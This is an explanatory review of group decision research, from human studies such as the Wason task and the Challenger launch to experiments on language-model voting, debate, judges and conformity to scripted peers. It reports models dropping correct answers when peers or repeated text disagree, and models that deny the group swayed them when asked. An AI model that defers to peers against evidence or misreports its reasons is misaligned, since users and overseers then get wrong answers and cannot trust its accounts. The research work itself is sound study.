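On some tasks, a single member with the right answer nearly always persuades the group. The usual example is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In one version, participants see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Participants must choose which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The answer is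 E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, cite a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil in which 10 to 20 percent of people solved this puzzle alone and 70 to 80 percent solved it after discussion in small groups. A majority vote would have made the results worse, since most people were wrong on their own. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called this pattern *truth wins*, meaning that the group adopts the right answer if one member has it. On other tasks he found *truth-supported wins*, where the group adopts the right answer only if at least two members have it.

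How much this matters depends on how hard the question is. The table applies each rule to groups of five choosing between two answers, where each member is right or wrong independently of the others.

| Rule | Right members needed | Group accuracy, members at 80% | Group accuracy, members at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 99.97% | 92.2% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | 99.3% | 66.3% |
| Majority | 3 | 94.2% | 31.7% |

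Truth wins only when a member can show that an answer is true. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) listed four conditions for this. The members must share a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to settle it. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when someone explains it, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. A maths problem can meet all these conditions, but a question about the capital of Pennsylvania usually can't. Someone who remembers that it is Harrisburg can only assert it, and the group is more likely to accept the answer if a second person remembers it too.

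Trouche and colleagues observed this with a shorter puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it's impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

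Alone, 22 percent of the students got this right, and after discussion in groups of three to five 63 percent did. Eleven of the 22 groups had at least one member who was right at the start, and all 11 ended up right. In five of those, a lone member talked round a group that had agreed on the wrong answer. A vote taken before the discussion would have thrown away the right answer in all five. (Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had a right member and then settled on a different answer, arguing that "married" and "not married" don't cover widowers or civil unions.)

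In four of the 11 groups, someone else was more confident than the person who was right, so confidence alone does not explain the results. Trouche and colleagues also tested arguments without a speaker by giving people a printed explanation from an earlier participant. On three short maths puzzles, readers who had been wrong switched to the right answer in 45 percent of cases, and nobody who had been right switched to a wrong one. Asch's design produces the reverse pattern because his accomplices gave a number without reasons, and there were no good reasons to give.

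Groups sometimes fail to adopt a correct answer even when it can be demonstrated. On one of three arithmetic problems that Trouche and colleagues gave to ten-year-olds, only eight of the 13 groups with a right member adopted the right answer. In an earlier study by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), pairs solved easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were alone in having the right answer tended not to mention it if they were unsure of it.

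### Groupthink and the Challenger launch

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis presented a theory centred on group members' silence about their doubts. He studied American foreign-policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had doubts about the invasion and later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings. Janis argued that close-knit groups come to value agreement above a realistic look at the alternatives when they are under stress, cut off from outside advice, and led by someone who has made a preference known. Members censor themselves, put pressure on anyone who objects, and assume that those who stay silent agree. For contrast, he described the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, where he thought similar groups had decided well.

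The theory became famous before there was much evidence for it. Janis knew how each case had ended before he looked for symptoms, and a historian who looks for suppressed doubts after a disaster will usually find some. Experiments can avoid that problem, but they have seldom produced the full pattern. In an early test, Flowers (1977) found that groups with a directive leader discussed fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, as Janis would predict, but group cohesiveness made no clear difference.

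Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Park (1990) found that researchers had tested only parts of the theory, with mixed results. Esser (1998) was more favourable, judging that case studies had broadly supported Janis but that laboratory work gave little support to the central role of cohesiveness. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) thought there was too little evidence for the complete theory and proposed a narrower version, in which members protect a shared image of the group when something threatens it. Directive leaders and self-censorship are therefore better supported as causes of bad decisions than groupthink as a single syndrome.

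The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger has become the standard disputed case of groupthink. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. On a conference call the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its recommendation. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

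To followers of Janis this looks like groupthink, because the doubters were pressured and a false unanimity followed. Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) made that case in detail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced the cause to years earlier. Seals had come back damaged from previous flights, and each time engineers and managers analysed the damage and accepted it as a tolerable risk, until damage that should have alarmed them looked normal. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, the people on the call were following their organisation's rules and habits, not protecting the harmony of a close-knit group.

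The two accounts lead to different remedies. If pressure in the meeting was the problem, a secret ballot or a firmer invitation to dissent might have helped. If Vaughan is right, stopping the launch would have required a different standard of proof. The engineers believed that cold was dangerous but couldn't demonstrate it to NASA's satisfaction, because seals had also been damaged on a warm day. In Laughlin's terms, their answer was right but not demonstrable, and the burden of proof had fallen on the people who wanted to wait. Vaughan's account seems stronger because it explains why the same seals had flown so often before.

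### Appointed dissenters and converging estimates

Janis recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held the minority view with groups in which a member was told to argue for it. They also varied whether the others knew what the appointed member really thought. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that an appointed critic could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held.

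Appointed critics can still help. Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with a single expert recommendation. Nemeth measured the ideas that people produced, and having more ideas doesn't necessarily make a decision more accurate. But Nemeth's comparison counts against the assumption that a group can get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to disagree.

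A group can also lose independent views without any argument. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate numerical facts, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for accuracy. The students estimated each fact five times. Between attempts, some saw the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw neither. Among students who saw either, estimates grew more similar and confidence rose, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate.

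An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people guess 60, 100 and 170, for an average of 110. After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 100, 110 and 120. The average is still 110, and the person who was exactly right is now off by 10. But the average individual error has fallen from nearly 37 to 10. Farrell (2011) made this point in reply to Lorenz and colleagues, arguing that social influence had improved the individual estimates. Whether convergence is a loss depends on whether anyone will use the separate estimates or only the pooled one.

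### What carries over to models

Many of the reasons people give in to a group have no obvious counterpart in a language model, which has no job to lose and won't have to face the other members the next day. In *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022), Nate Meikle, a business professor who studies expertise in work teams, says that a team member may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right. A model has no boss in that sense, but it may still have learned to defer, from human writing or from training that rewarded agreeable replies. Models may therefore conform even with nothing at stake, but human motives shouldn't be assumed to explain it.

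Informational influence transfers more easily to AI models, since it requires only that one member treat another's answer as evidence. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard imagined a person who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring or computing machine gives a different answer. They wrote that the machine's answer might well change the person's mind, and that hardly anyone would call that a wish to fit in. The same holds when one machine responds to another's answer. A member that goes along for this reason makes a mistake only if it overestimates how reliable or independent its peers are.

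Remedies for conformity in people also differ in how likely they are to work on models. Anonymity protects people from ridicule, and there is no particular reason to expect it to help a model. Writing down a first answer may work on people partly because they feel bound by it, which may not be true of a model. But a developer can store each model's first answer and count those as the votes, regardless of what the model says later. Sincere dissenters have an advantage over appointed ones in human groups, but it is less clear whether this applies to models. Developers often assign a model the role of critic, and only experiments on models can show whether its peers respond differently to an assigned objection than to one that a model reached by itself.

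As a variation to try later, Asch suggested telling a subject how a group had judged the lines, with no group in the room. This would separate the knowledge that others disagree from the pressure of their presence. A language model in a group is normally in the same position as this subject, because it receives the other models' answers only as text.

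## Records of votes: how often the outvoted answer was right

He and colleagues had three models debate 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After debate, the final answers still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1 percent), and the lone model was right in 175 of those splits (25.5 percent). If members are independent and each is right 80 percent of the time, voting theory predicts that the lone member will be right in 20 percent of such splits with two answer options and about 8 percent with four. The outvoted answers were therefore right more often than independent errors would suggest, but siding with the majority was still much the better choice.

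The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All were small models, and by late 2026 they were old. Each was also assigned a role: GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep its answer unless it found a real error in its own reasoning, while Claude was told that confident arguments could sometimes sway it. These instructions, rather than the models' knowledge, may explain some of the splits.

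| Benchmark | Splits | Lone model right | Right flips by the classifier | Wrong flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 115 | 47.0% | 3 | 2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33 | 42.4% | 5 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 27.6% | 3 | 0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 76 | 21.1% | 11 | 0 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths exams) | 236 | 20.8% | 16 | 7 |
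| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 14.0% | 1 | 0 |
| All | 686 | 25.5% | 39 | 9 |

Rates varied widely around the average. On CommonsenseQA the lone model was right nearly half the time, perhaps because its questions have several plausible answers. On WinoGrande it was right in one split out of seven.

He and colleagues count the other 511 splits as cases where the majority was right. With more than two options, both sides can be wrong, so the majority was probably right in fewer than 511 of them, and always siding with the lone model would lower accuracy somewhat less than they calculate.

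WinoGrande questions have only two options, so the outvoted answer was right whenever the majority was wrong. The majority was right in 129 of the 150 splits, or 86 percent, and the outvoted answer was right in the other 21. The vote's overall score of 84.6 percent implies that the group was right on 152 of the 182 questions where all three models agreed, or 84 percent, so unanimous answers were no more reliable than split ones. If three independent models were each right 86 percent of the time, about one in 230 of their unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with about one in six here. Some of the 30 unanimous errors may come from flawed questions and some from shared mistakes. In others, a model may have had the right answer before the debate and dropped it.

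Across all six benchmarks, the vote was wrong on about 450 questions. A lone dissenting model had the right answer on 175 of them, or about 39 percent. The other 61 percent had no correct minority, by He and colleagues' count.

### A classifier that sometimes overturns the vote

A classifier trained by He and colleagues decides when to use the lone model's answer instead of the majority's. It takes 22 measurements of each debate as input. Ten describe behaviour, such as how many members changed their answers, whether the lone model held its position throughout, and how often members endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the vote. The other eight come from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, which rated the arguments without seeing the right answer. The classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the lone model is right. If the estimate is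 above a threshold, the lone model's answer replaces the group's.

It flipped 48 of the 686 splits, and 39 of those flips (81.2 percent) were correct. Accuracy rose by 1.71 points, compared with the ten points a perfect chooser would have gained.

These figures are too optimistic because of how He and colleagues chose the thresholds. They first trained the classifier on four fifths of the splits and applied it to the remaining fifth, rotating until every split had a prediction from a classifier that hadn't seen it. That step is sound, but they then tried 91 thresholds on those predictions for each benchmark, kept the one with the largest net gain, and reported its gain on the same predictions. A very high threshold flips almost nothing, so it can lose almost nothing. Even a useless classifier would therefore score about zero or better on every benchmark, so the positive results on all six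 are weak evidence that this one works. On WinoGrande the whole gain is one flip, at a threshold of 0.94. They repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds, but this doesn't remove the bias, because every run tunes its thresholds in the same way on the same questions.

With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain falls to 1.08 points, and He and colleagues chose that threshold, too, after seeing the results. The classifier does seem to pick up a real signal, since any single threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 gave a net gain, but its gain on new questions is unknown. The researchers acknowledge the risk of overfitting, which is largest on the small benchmarks.

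Given a right lone model and a wrong one, the classifier scored the right one higher 96 percent of the time on GSM8K, 61 percent on CommonsenseQA and 58 percent on WinoGrande. This measure needs no threshold, and guessing would give 50 percent. The results fit Laughlin's finding that a lone member of a human group could win the others over if the answer was demonstrable. When a dissenter points out an arithmetic slip, the record contains evidence that a classifier can use, but it mostly doesn't when the dissenter has a better sense of what a pronoun refers to.

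When a group switched to a wrong answer, the dissenter had usually behaved like one who was right. It held its position, seemed to bring new arguments and sounded confident. GPT-4o mini, which had been told to resist the group, was the lone dissenter in six of the nine cases. Consistency made a wrong minority look credible, as it did in Moscovici's experiment, where the minority kept calling blue slides green.

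### A judge that read the whole debate

He and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the complete debates and had it pick the right answer directly. It made 70 right flips and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. They attribute the drop to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters.

From these counts, the judge also seems to have intervened too readily. It sided with 40 percent of the lone models that were right and 18 percent of those that were wrong, so it could tell them apart to some extent. But because the wrong ones were 2.9 times as common, it had to side with right ones at 2.9 times the rate of wrong ones to break even, and its ratio was 2.2. The classifier's ratio was nearly 13, which it achieved by flipping far fewer splits. The judge had no threshold to meet before overturning a vote, and it might have done better if it had intervened only when it was very sure. The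 comparison therefore doesn't establish that a language model is worse than a classifier at spotting when a lone model is right.

### The vote against its best member

A developer who knows which model is best can use it alone, so a vote has to beat that model to be useful. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) makes this comparison for every possible group of three from a pool of models, each answering alone. Two of the three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and TruthfulQA, are multiple-choice. On the third, MuSiQue, models combine facts from several paragraphs and write a short answer.

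| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the pool | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Groups of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Groups whose vote beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Same, with the best member chosen on other questions | 16.15% | 12.81% | 3.42% |
| Average difference from the best member, in points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |
| Times the others outvoted the best member when it was right, per time they rescued it when it was wrong | 2.72 | 3.30 | 3.93 |

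In each of these groups, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. Every group could therefore have outscored its best member, but voting nearly always lost more correct answers than it gained.

Comparing a vote with the group's best member is a much harsher test than comparing it with the average member. Suppose three models score 90, 75 and 75 percent and their vote scores 85 percent. The vote is five points better than the average member but five points worse than the best one. Because the best member is usually right, the others have more chances to overturn its right answers than to correct its errors.

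Kim first picked the best member using the same questions that scored the vote, so that member's score included some luck. This made the test even harder for the vote to pass. When Kim instead picked the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won more often, as the fourth row of the table shows. A developer with no test data could easily pick a worse model, and the vote protects against that.

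The low rates also reflect which groups Kim counted. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro ranged from 49 to 85 percent, and Kim included every combination, such as one strong model with two weak ones. Developers would have no good reason to build such a group. The rate of about 10 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a well-chosen group beats its best member.

For three members, the vote's accuracy follows from how often they fail together:

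vote accuracy = 1 − 3D + 2F

Here D is the share of questions that a pair of members both get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share that all three get wrong. The vote fails whenever at least two members do. Adding up the three pairs (3D) counts each failure by all three members three times, so the formula adds back 2F to count it only once. In the invented group of the first section, exactly two members were wrong on ten questions and all three on five. The three pairs therefore have 10 + 15 = 25 joint failures per 100 questions, and 100 − 25 + 10 gives 85, the score in that example.

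Kim mainly studied whether developers can use common measures of diversity to choose which models to combine. One measure, the share of questions that at least one of a pair of models gets wrong, had a correlation of between 0.97 and 0.99 with the group's average error rate. A developer who picks the group with the most "diversity" by this measure will therefore mostly pick poor models. Among groups of similar accuracy, those with fewer joint failures gained more on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, though the formula makes some such relation inevitable. When Kim tried to predict gains on new questions from the three members' individual accuracies, adding any of the five diversity measures made no material difference.

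### When a weaker partner helps

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, worked out what a weaker model must contribute to be worth adding. Ten open models each answered every question 24 times, and Ali pooled the answers of two models at a time, giving the stronger one 60 percent of the weight. The weaker model can still win such a vote if the stronger one spreads its 24 answers over several options while the weaker one gives the same answer nearly every time.

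Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and d the share that only the stronger one gets right. The questions that both get right add equally to their scores, so the gap G between the two scores comes entirely from the rest:

d = r + G

The stronger model always has more lone right answers to lose than the weaker one has to contribute. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the pooled vote turned 33.8 percent of the weaker model's lone right answers into rescues, on average over the 45 pairs. It lost 16.5 percent of the stronger model's. Leaving out small effects on the remaining questions, the net gain is about

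0.338r − 0.165(r + G)

If the weaker model is the only one to answer correctly on 8 questions out of 100 and trails the stronger model by 10 points, voting gains 2.7 correct answers and loses 3.0. If it trails by 3 points, voting still gains 2.7 but loses only 1.8. At these rates, adding the weaker model helps only if the number of questions per 100 that it alone gets right is at least about equal to the gap in points.

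Many pairs fail that test. At this weighting, 20 of the 45 pairs beat their stronger member on SuperGPQA, by at most 2.7 points. Eleven pairs did so on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Seven did so on 98 digital-forensics questions that the models investigated with software tools, and the average pair lost 3.5 points there.

Ali tested the weights more strictly than He and colleagues tested their thresholds, choosing a weight for each SuperGPQA pair on 40 percent of the questions and scoring it on the other 60 percent. The average pair gained 0.51 points with these weights and lost 0.77 points with equal weights.

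Newer and larger models follow the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks with checkable answers. Combining the models rarely beat the best single model without a strong signal about which model to use for each question. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2 percent of the open-ended mathematics questions, so no rule that picks one of their answers could get those questions right. A standard statistical model of correlated errors (a Gaussian copula) predicted only 2.3 percent.

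### Sixteen answers from one model

A single model that answers a question repeatedly can also outvote its own correct answers. Ma and Zhang had three open reasoning models answer each of 150 contest problems 16 times. The most frequent answer was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and the right answer appeared at least once among the 16 in 87.7 percent. Always choosing the right answer when it appeared would therefore add 9.3 points and correct 43 percent of the wrong votes. That share is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 32 to 56 percent, because the wrong votes came from only 57 different problems.

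Ma and Zhang's rule overturns the vote when enough of eight programs agree on a different answer, which can come from outside the original 16 answers. They also applied the rule to eight answers from more reasoning by the same model and to eight from a second model. The table gives the net gain in percentage points. Each of the two rows for a second model is an average over three pairs.

| Source of the eight answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | All 8 |
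|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning, same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

When the vote was wrong, more reasoning by the same model overrode it in fewer than 5 percent of cases. At least five of the eight new answers repeated the same mistake in 31 percent of cases, and the new answers reached no agreement in 60 percent.

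Programs repeated the mistake in only 11 percent of cases and overrode the vote in 20 percent. A program that searches all the possibilities can also go wrong, but apparently less often in the same way as a written argument. A smaller comparison suggests that running the programs mattered. When one of the models had to predict what its own programs would print, its predictions produced no overrides in the test set. Running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though the overrides came from only five problems. Programs also help only if they work, and in 29 percent of the wrong votes, fewer than five of the eight gave a usable answer.

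The largest gains came from a more accurate second model, but they mostly disappear when the results are compared with that model alone. The weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.6 percent by itself and 83.6 percent with overrides from the strongest, Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.2 percent with its own 16 answers and 84.0 percent with only the eight it had contributed to the overrides, so the weaker model's 16 answers added computation without improving accuracy.

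The most promising pair was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, the two stronger models. Together they reached about 86 percent, 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.7 to +4.4 points, so 150 problems are too few to tell whether the improvement is real or due to chance.

Ma and Zhang also tried a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, which chose among the weakest model's five most frequent answers. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of problems and fell by 1.1 on an earlier set. In their work and in He and colleagues', judges were too unreliable at choosing among answers to be trusted without a test on the questions at hand.

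### Judging the argument at the point where it splits

A judge that reads several complete arguments has to compare long texts that may agree for most of their length. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this task with a system called AgentAuditor. The system splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean roughly the same, producing a tree that branches where the agents' arguments diverge. At each fork, a language model compares the next few steps of the competing branches, checks them for errors and unsupported assumptions, and picks one branch.

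In one example, the agents work out how many pizzas to buy when cheese pizzas have 12 slices and pepperoni pizzas have eight. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them into pizzas. Another counts a person who isn't eating. Two of the three answers are wrong, but each contains only one faulty step, which is all the auditor has to find.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. They balanced the examples so that the auditor could not reliably find the right answer by following the larger group. Unlike most studies, theirs gives separate results for questions where the majority was right and questions where only a minority was. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

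| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge reading the full arguments | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, the ordinary judge overturned 10.4 percent of correct majority answers and recovered 6.7 percent of correct minority answers. It would have beaten majority voting only if correct minorities had been at least one and a half times as common as correct majorities. AgentAuditor overturned 2.7 percent and recovered 65.4 percent, so it beats majority voting if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The results on AMC, a set of competition problems, are much less certain because the percentages appear to come from groups of only about a dozen questions, where a single question changes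 the result by eight or nine percentage points.

Overriding the vote lost more correct answers on questions about facts. Yang and colleagues tested three agents on MuSiQue and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On MuSiQue the trained auditor raised accuracy from 29.8 to 34.2 percent, although only 25.8 percent of its overrides were right. Most of the others replaced one wrong answer with another, which left accuracy unchanged. Per 100 questions, their figures work out to about 7.8 rescues, 3.4 regressions and 19 exchanges of one wrong answer for another. The net gain of 4.4 points doesn't show that the regressions amount to nearly a quarter of the answers the vote had right on questions where the agents disagreed.

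On TriviaQA, the auditor overrode the vote less often, 38.8 percent of its overrides were right, and accuracy rose by 3.5 points. An ordinary judge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Much of AgentAuditor's gain came from training. With instructions alone, it gained 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA, so a developer who has no questions with known answers for training should expect a smaller gain.

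Some of the auditor's choices were also close to arbitrary. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the branches, the auditor changed 12 percent of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6 percent on TriviaQA. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same because about as many changes helped as hurt.

### The gap between a perfect chooser and a usable rule

The table shows results, in percent, for the vote, the best rule tested, and a perfect chooser, which is right whenever any member is.

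| Record | Vote | Perfect chooser | Tested rule | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, six benchmarks | 74.3 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 17% |
| Ma and Zhang, contest mathematics | 78.4 | 87.7 | 81.0 | 28% |
| Yang and colleagues, MuSiQue | 29.8 | 41.7 | 34.2 | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, TriviaQA | 59.9 | 69.4 | 63.4 | 37% |

Tuned thresholds inflate the first figure. The second is for programs, which can produce right answers that no model had given, so the same ceiling doesn't really apply to them. Even so, the tested rules closed between about a sixth and a little over a third of the gap.

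The share of the vote's errors that a better way of choosing among the agents' answers could correct differs between tasks. When the vote was wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83.1 percent of cases on MuSiQue and 76.2 percent on TriviaQA. In He and colleagues' debates the figure was about 61 percent. For questions like those in MuSiQue, better agents could help far more than a better way of choosing among their answers.

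Adding members to a group raises its ceiling, the score it would get if a perfect chooser picked from its members' answers, faster than it raises its actual results. Ali's best group of three on SuperGPQA had a ceiling 17.2 points above its strongest member's score, but the best weights, chosen in hindsight, gained 3.7 points. The ceiling includes every lucky guess, and a larger group makes more of them. A member that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, but its argument contains nothing to help a judge or a classifier recognise that the answer is right.

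Some right answers are also unstable. Kim repeated 553 TruthfulQA answers with the models' deliberate randomness switched off, and 3.1 percent of them still changed. A model that gave the only right answer in a stored vote may therefore not give it again. Collecting repeated answers, as Ali did with 24 per model, at least helps distinguish a model that is reliably right from one that was right once.

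### Different histories behind the same tally

In Kim's and Ali's records, every member answered independently, so none had given in to the others. After a debate, the final vote looks the same whether the only correct model was alone from the start or another model had agreed with it and then switched.

He and colleagues collected first answers, and their classifier uses the number of changes as one of its inputs. But their figure of 25.5 percent covers only members who still dissented after two rounds. It excludes correct dissenters who gave in and wrong dissenters whom the others persuaded, so the rate among dissenters before the debate could be higher or lower.

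Even a complete record of answers doesn't show why one model disagreed with the rest. It may have had information the others lacked, guessed, followed its role, or answered a different reading of the question. In three of the classifier's nine wrong flips, the question was ambiguous and the lone model had given a reasonable answer that the answer key didn't accept.

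## Staged majorities: testing one model against scripted peers

Researchers can measure how strongly peers sway a model by staging the majority. The model first answers a question alone, then reads that several invented peers chose a different answer, and answers again. Because researchers control whether the majority is right, the test can measure beneficial revisions as well as harmful ones, unlike Asch's line task.

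### Wrong peers and right peers

Qu and colleagues measured the rates of harmful and beneficial revision in four open models, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model saw short statements from six named peers, such as "I am leaning toward (D)". In the baseline group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Harmful revision rose from 15.6 percent in the baseline to 62.9 percent when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Beneficial revision rose from 32.7 percent to 51.5 percent when all six were right. The researchers concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

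| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

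The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time. Gemma rarely changed its answers, which protected most of its right ones but meant it accepted only one correction in twenty. Mistral was unstable, changing 44.3 percent of its answers even when all six peers said they weren't sure.

Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between harm and benefit. The scripted peers gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not enough to help it solve a question it had missed. The questions a model first got wrong are also probably harder than those it got right. The lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation, since a model can copy a peer's letter without solving the question, and Qwen did so on 98 percent of its mistakes.

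The baseline may matter more. In the mixed group, the right answer had three votes and each wrong answer had one. That split already helped the model keep right answers and correct wrong ones, so there was less room for unanimous right peers to improve the results. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) used a more neutral baseline, a plain request to double-check the answer, and tested six models on the same pool of questions.

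| Text shown before the second answer | Right answers lost to a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers corrected by a right one |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check, no suggestion | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six lines giving an answer, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Six numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six named peers, conversational style | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

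By this measure, named peers raised harmful revision by 56.5 points and beneficial revision by 55.8, so the asymmetry almost disappears. The two experiments differ, because Hu and Qu added two smaller Qwen models and their wrong suggestion was always the wrong option that the model ranked most plausible. But their figures suggest that these models are about as easy to correct as to mislead, and that much of the original gap came from the mixed group.

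The table also suggests that "conformity" may be the wrong word. Six unattributed lines reading "The answer is B" overturned about as many right answers as six named peers did. The models may be treating repeated text as evidence, which would be closer to Deutsch and Gerard's informational influence than to a wish for approval. In a smaller test on two models, an unattributed wrong suggestion overturned 97 percent of right answers, and the same lines still overturned 52 percent when the prompt called them an unrelated random string. A wrong answer repeated in a search result or a log file might therefore mislead a model as often as a group of mistaken peers would.

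Wrong peers also affect models that are already wrong. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 56.8 percent of initially wrong answers changed to the wrong answer that the peers agreed on. These switches don't change the model's accuracy, but they can let a wrong answer win a vote that it would usually lose if the mistakes were scattered across different answers.

### Peers with a track record

An earlier benchmark, BenchForm, also tests whether a model learns to trust or distrust its peers. In *Do As We Do, Not As You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built it from 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require reasoning. They tested 11 models under five protocols. Six scripted peers answer before the model.

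| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers on the final question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | None |
| Correct Guidance | None | All right |
| Wrong Guidance | None | All wrong |
| Trust | All right | All wrong |
| Doubt | All wrong | All right |

GPT-4o gave up 24.4 percent of its right answers when faced with wrong peers who had no history, and 37.9 percent when the wrong peers had been right before. Across the largest model from each of five families, the average rose from 23.5 to 31.3 percent. Giving more weight to peers who have been reliable is generally sensible, but it makes a model more likely to adopt their mistakes. Google's Gemma2-27B was an exception, following peers with a good record less often than those with no history.

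The Doubt protocol produced the most errors, averaging 47.2 percent. Weng and colleagues count these errors as conformity too, but the peers answer the final question correctly, so a model that gets it wrong has rejected the group's answer. A model can therefore abandon a correct answer that it would have given on its own, because peers that seem unreliable now support it.

The rates in BenchForm aren't directly comparable with those of Qu and colleagues, who leave the model's solo answer in the conversation when the peers speak. In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues take that answer from a separate run, so the model can't see it.

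Weng and colleagues also asked models why they had chosen an answer that followed the group. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. Asking a model whether its peers swayed it is therefore a poor way to detect conformity.

### What makes a majority persuasive

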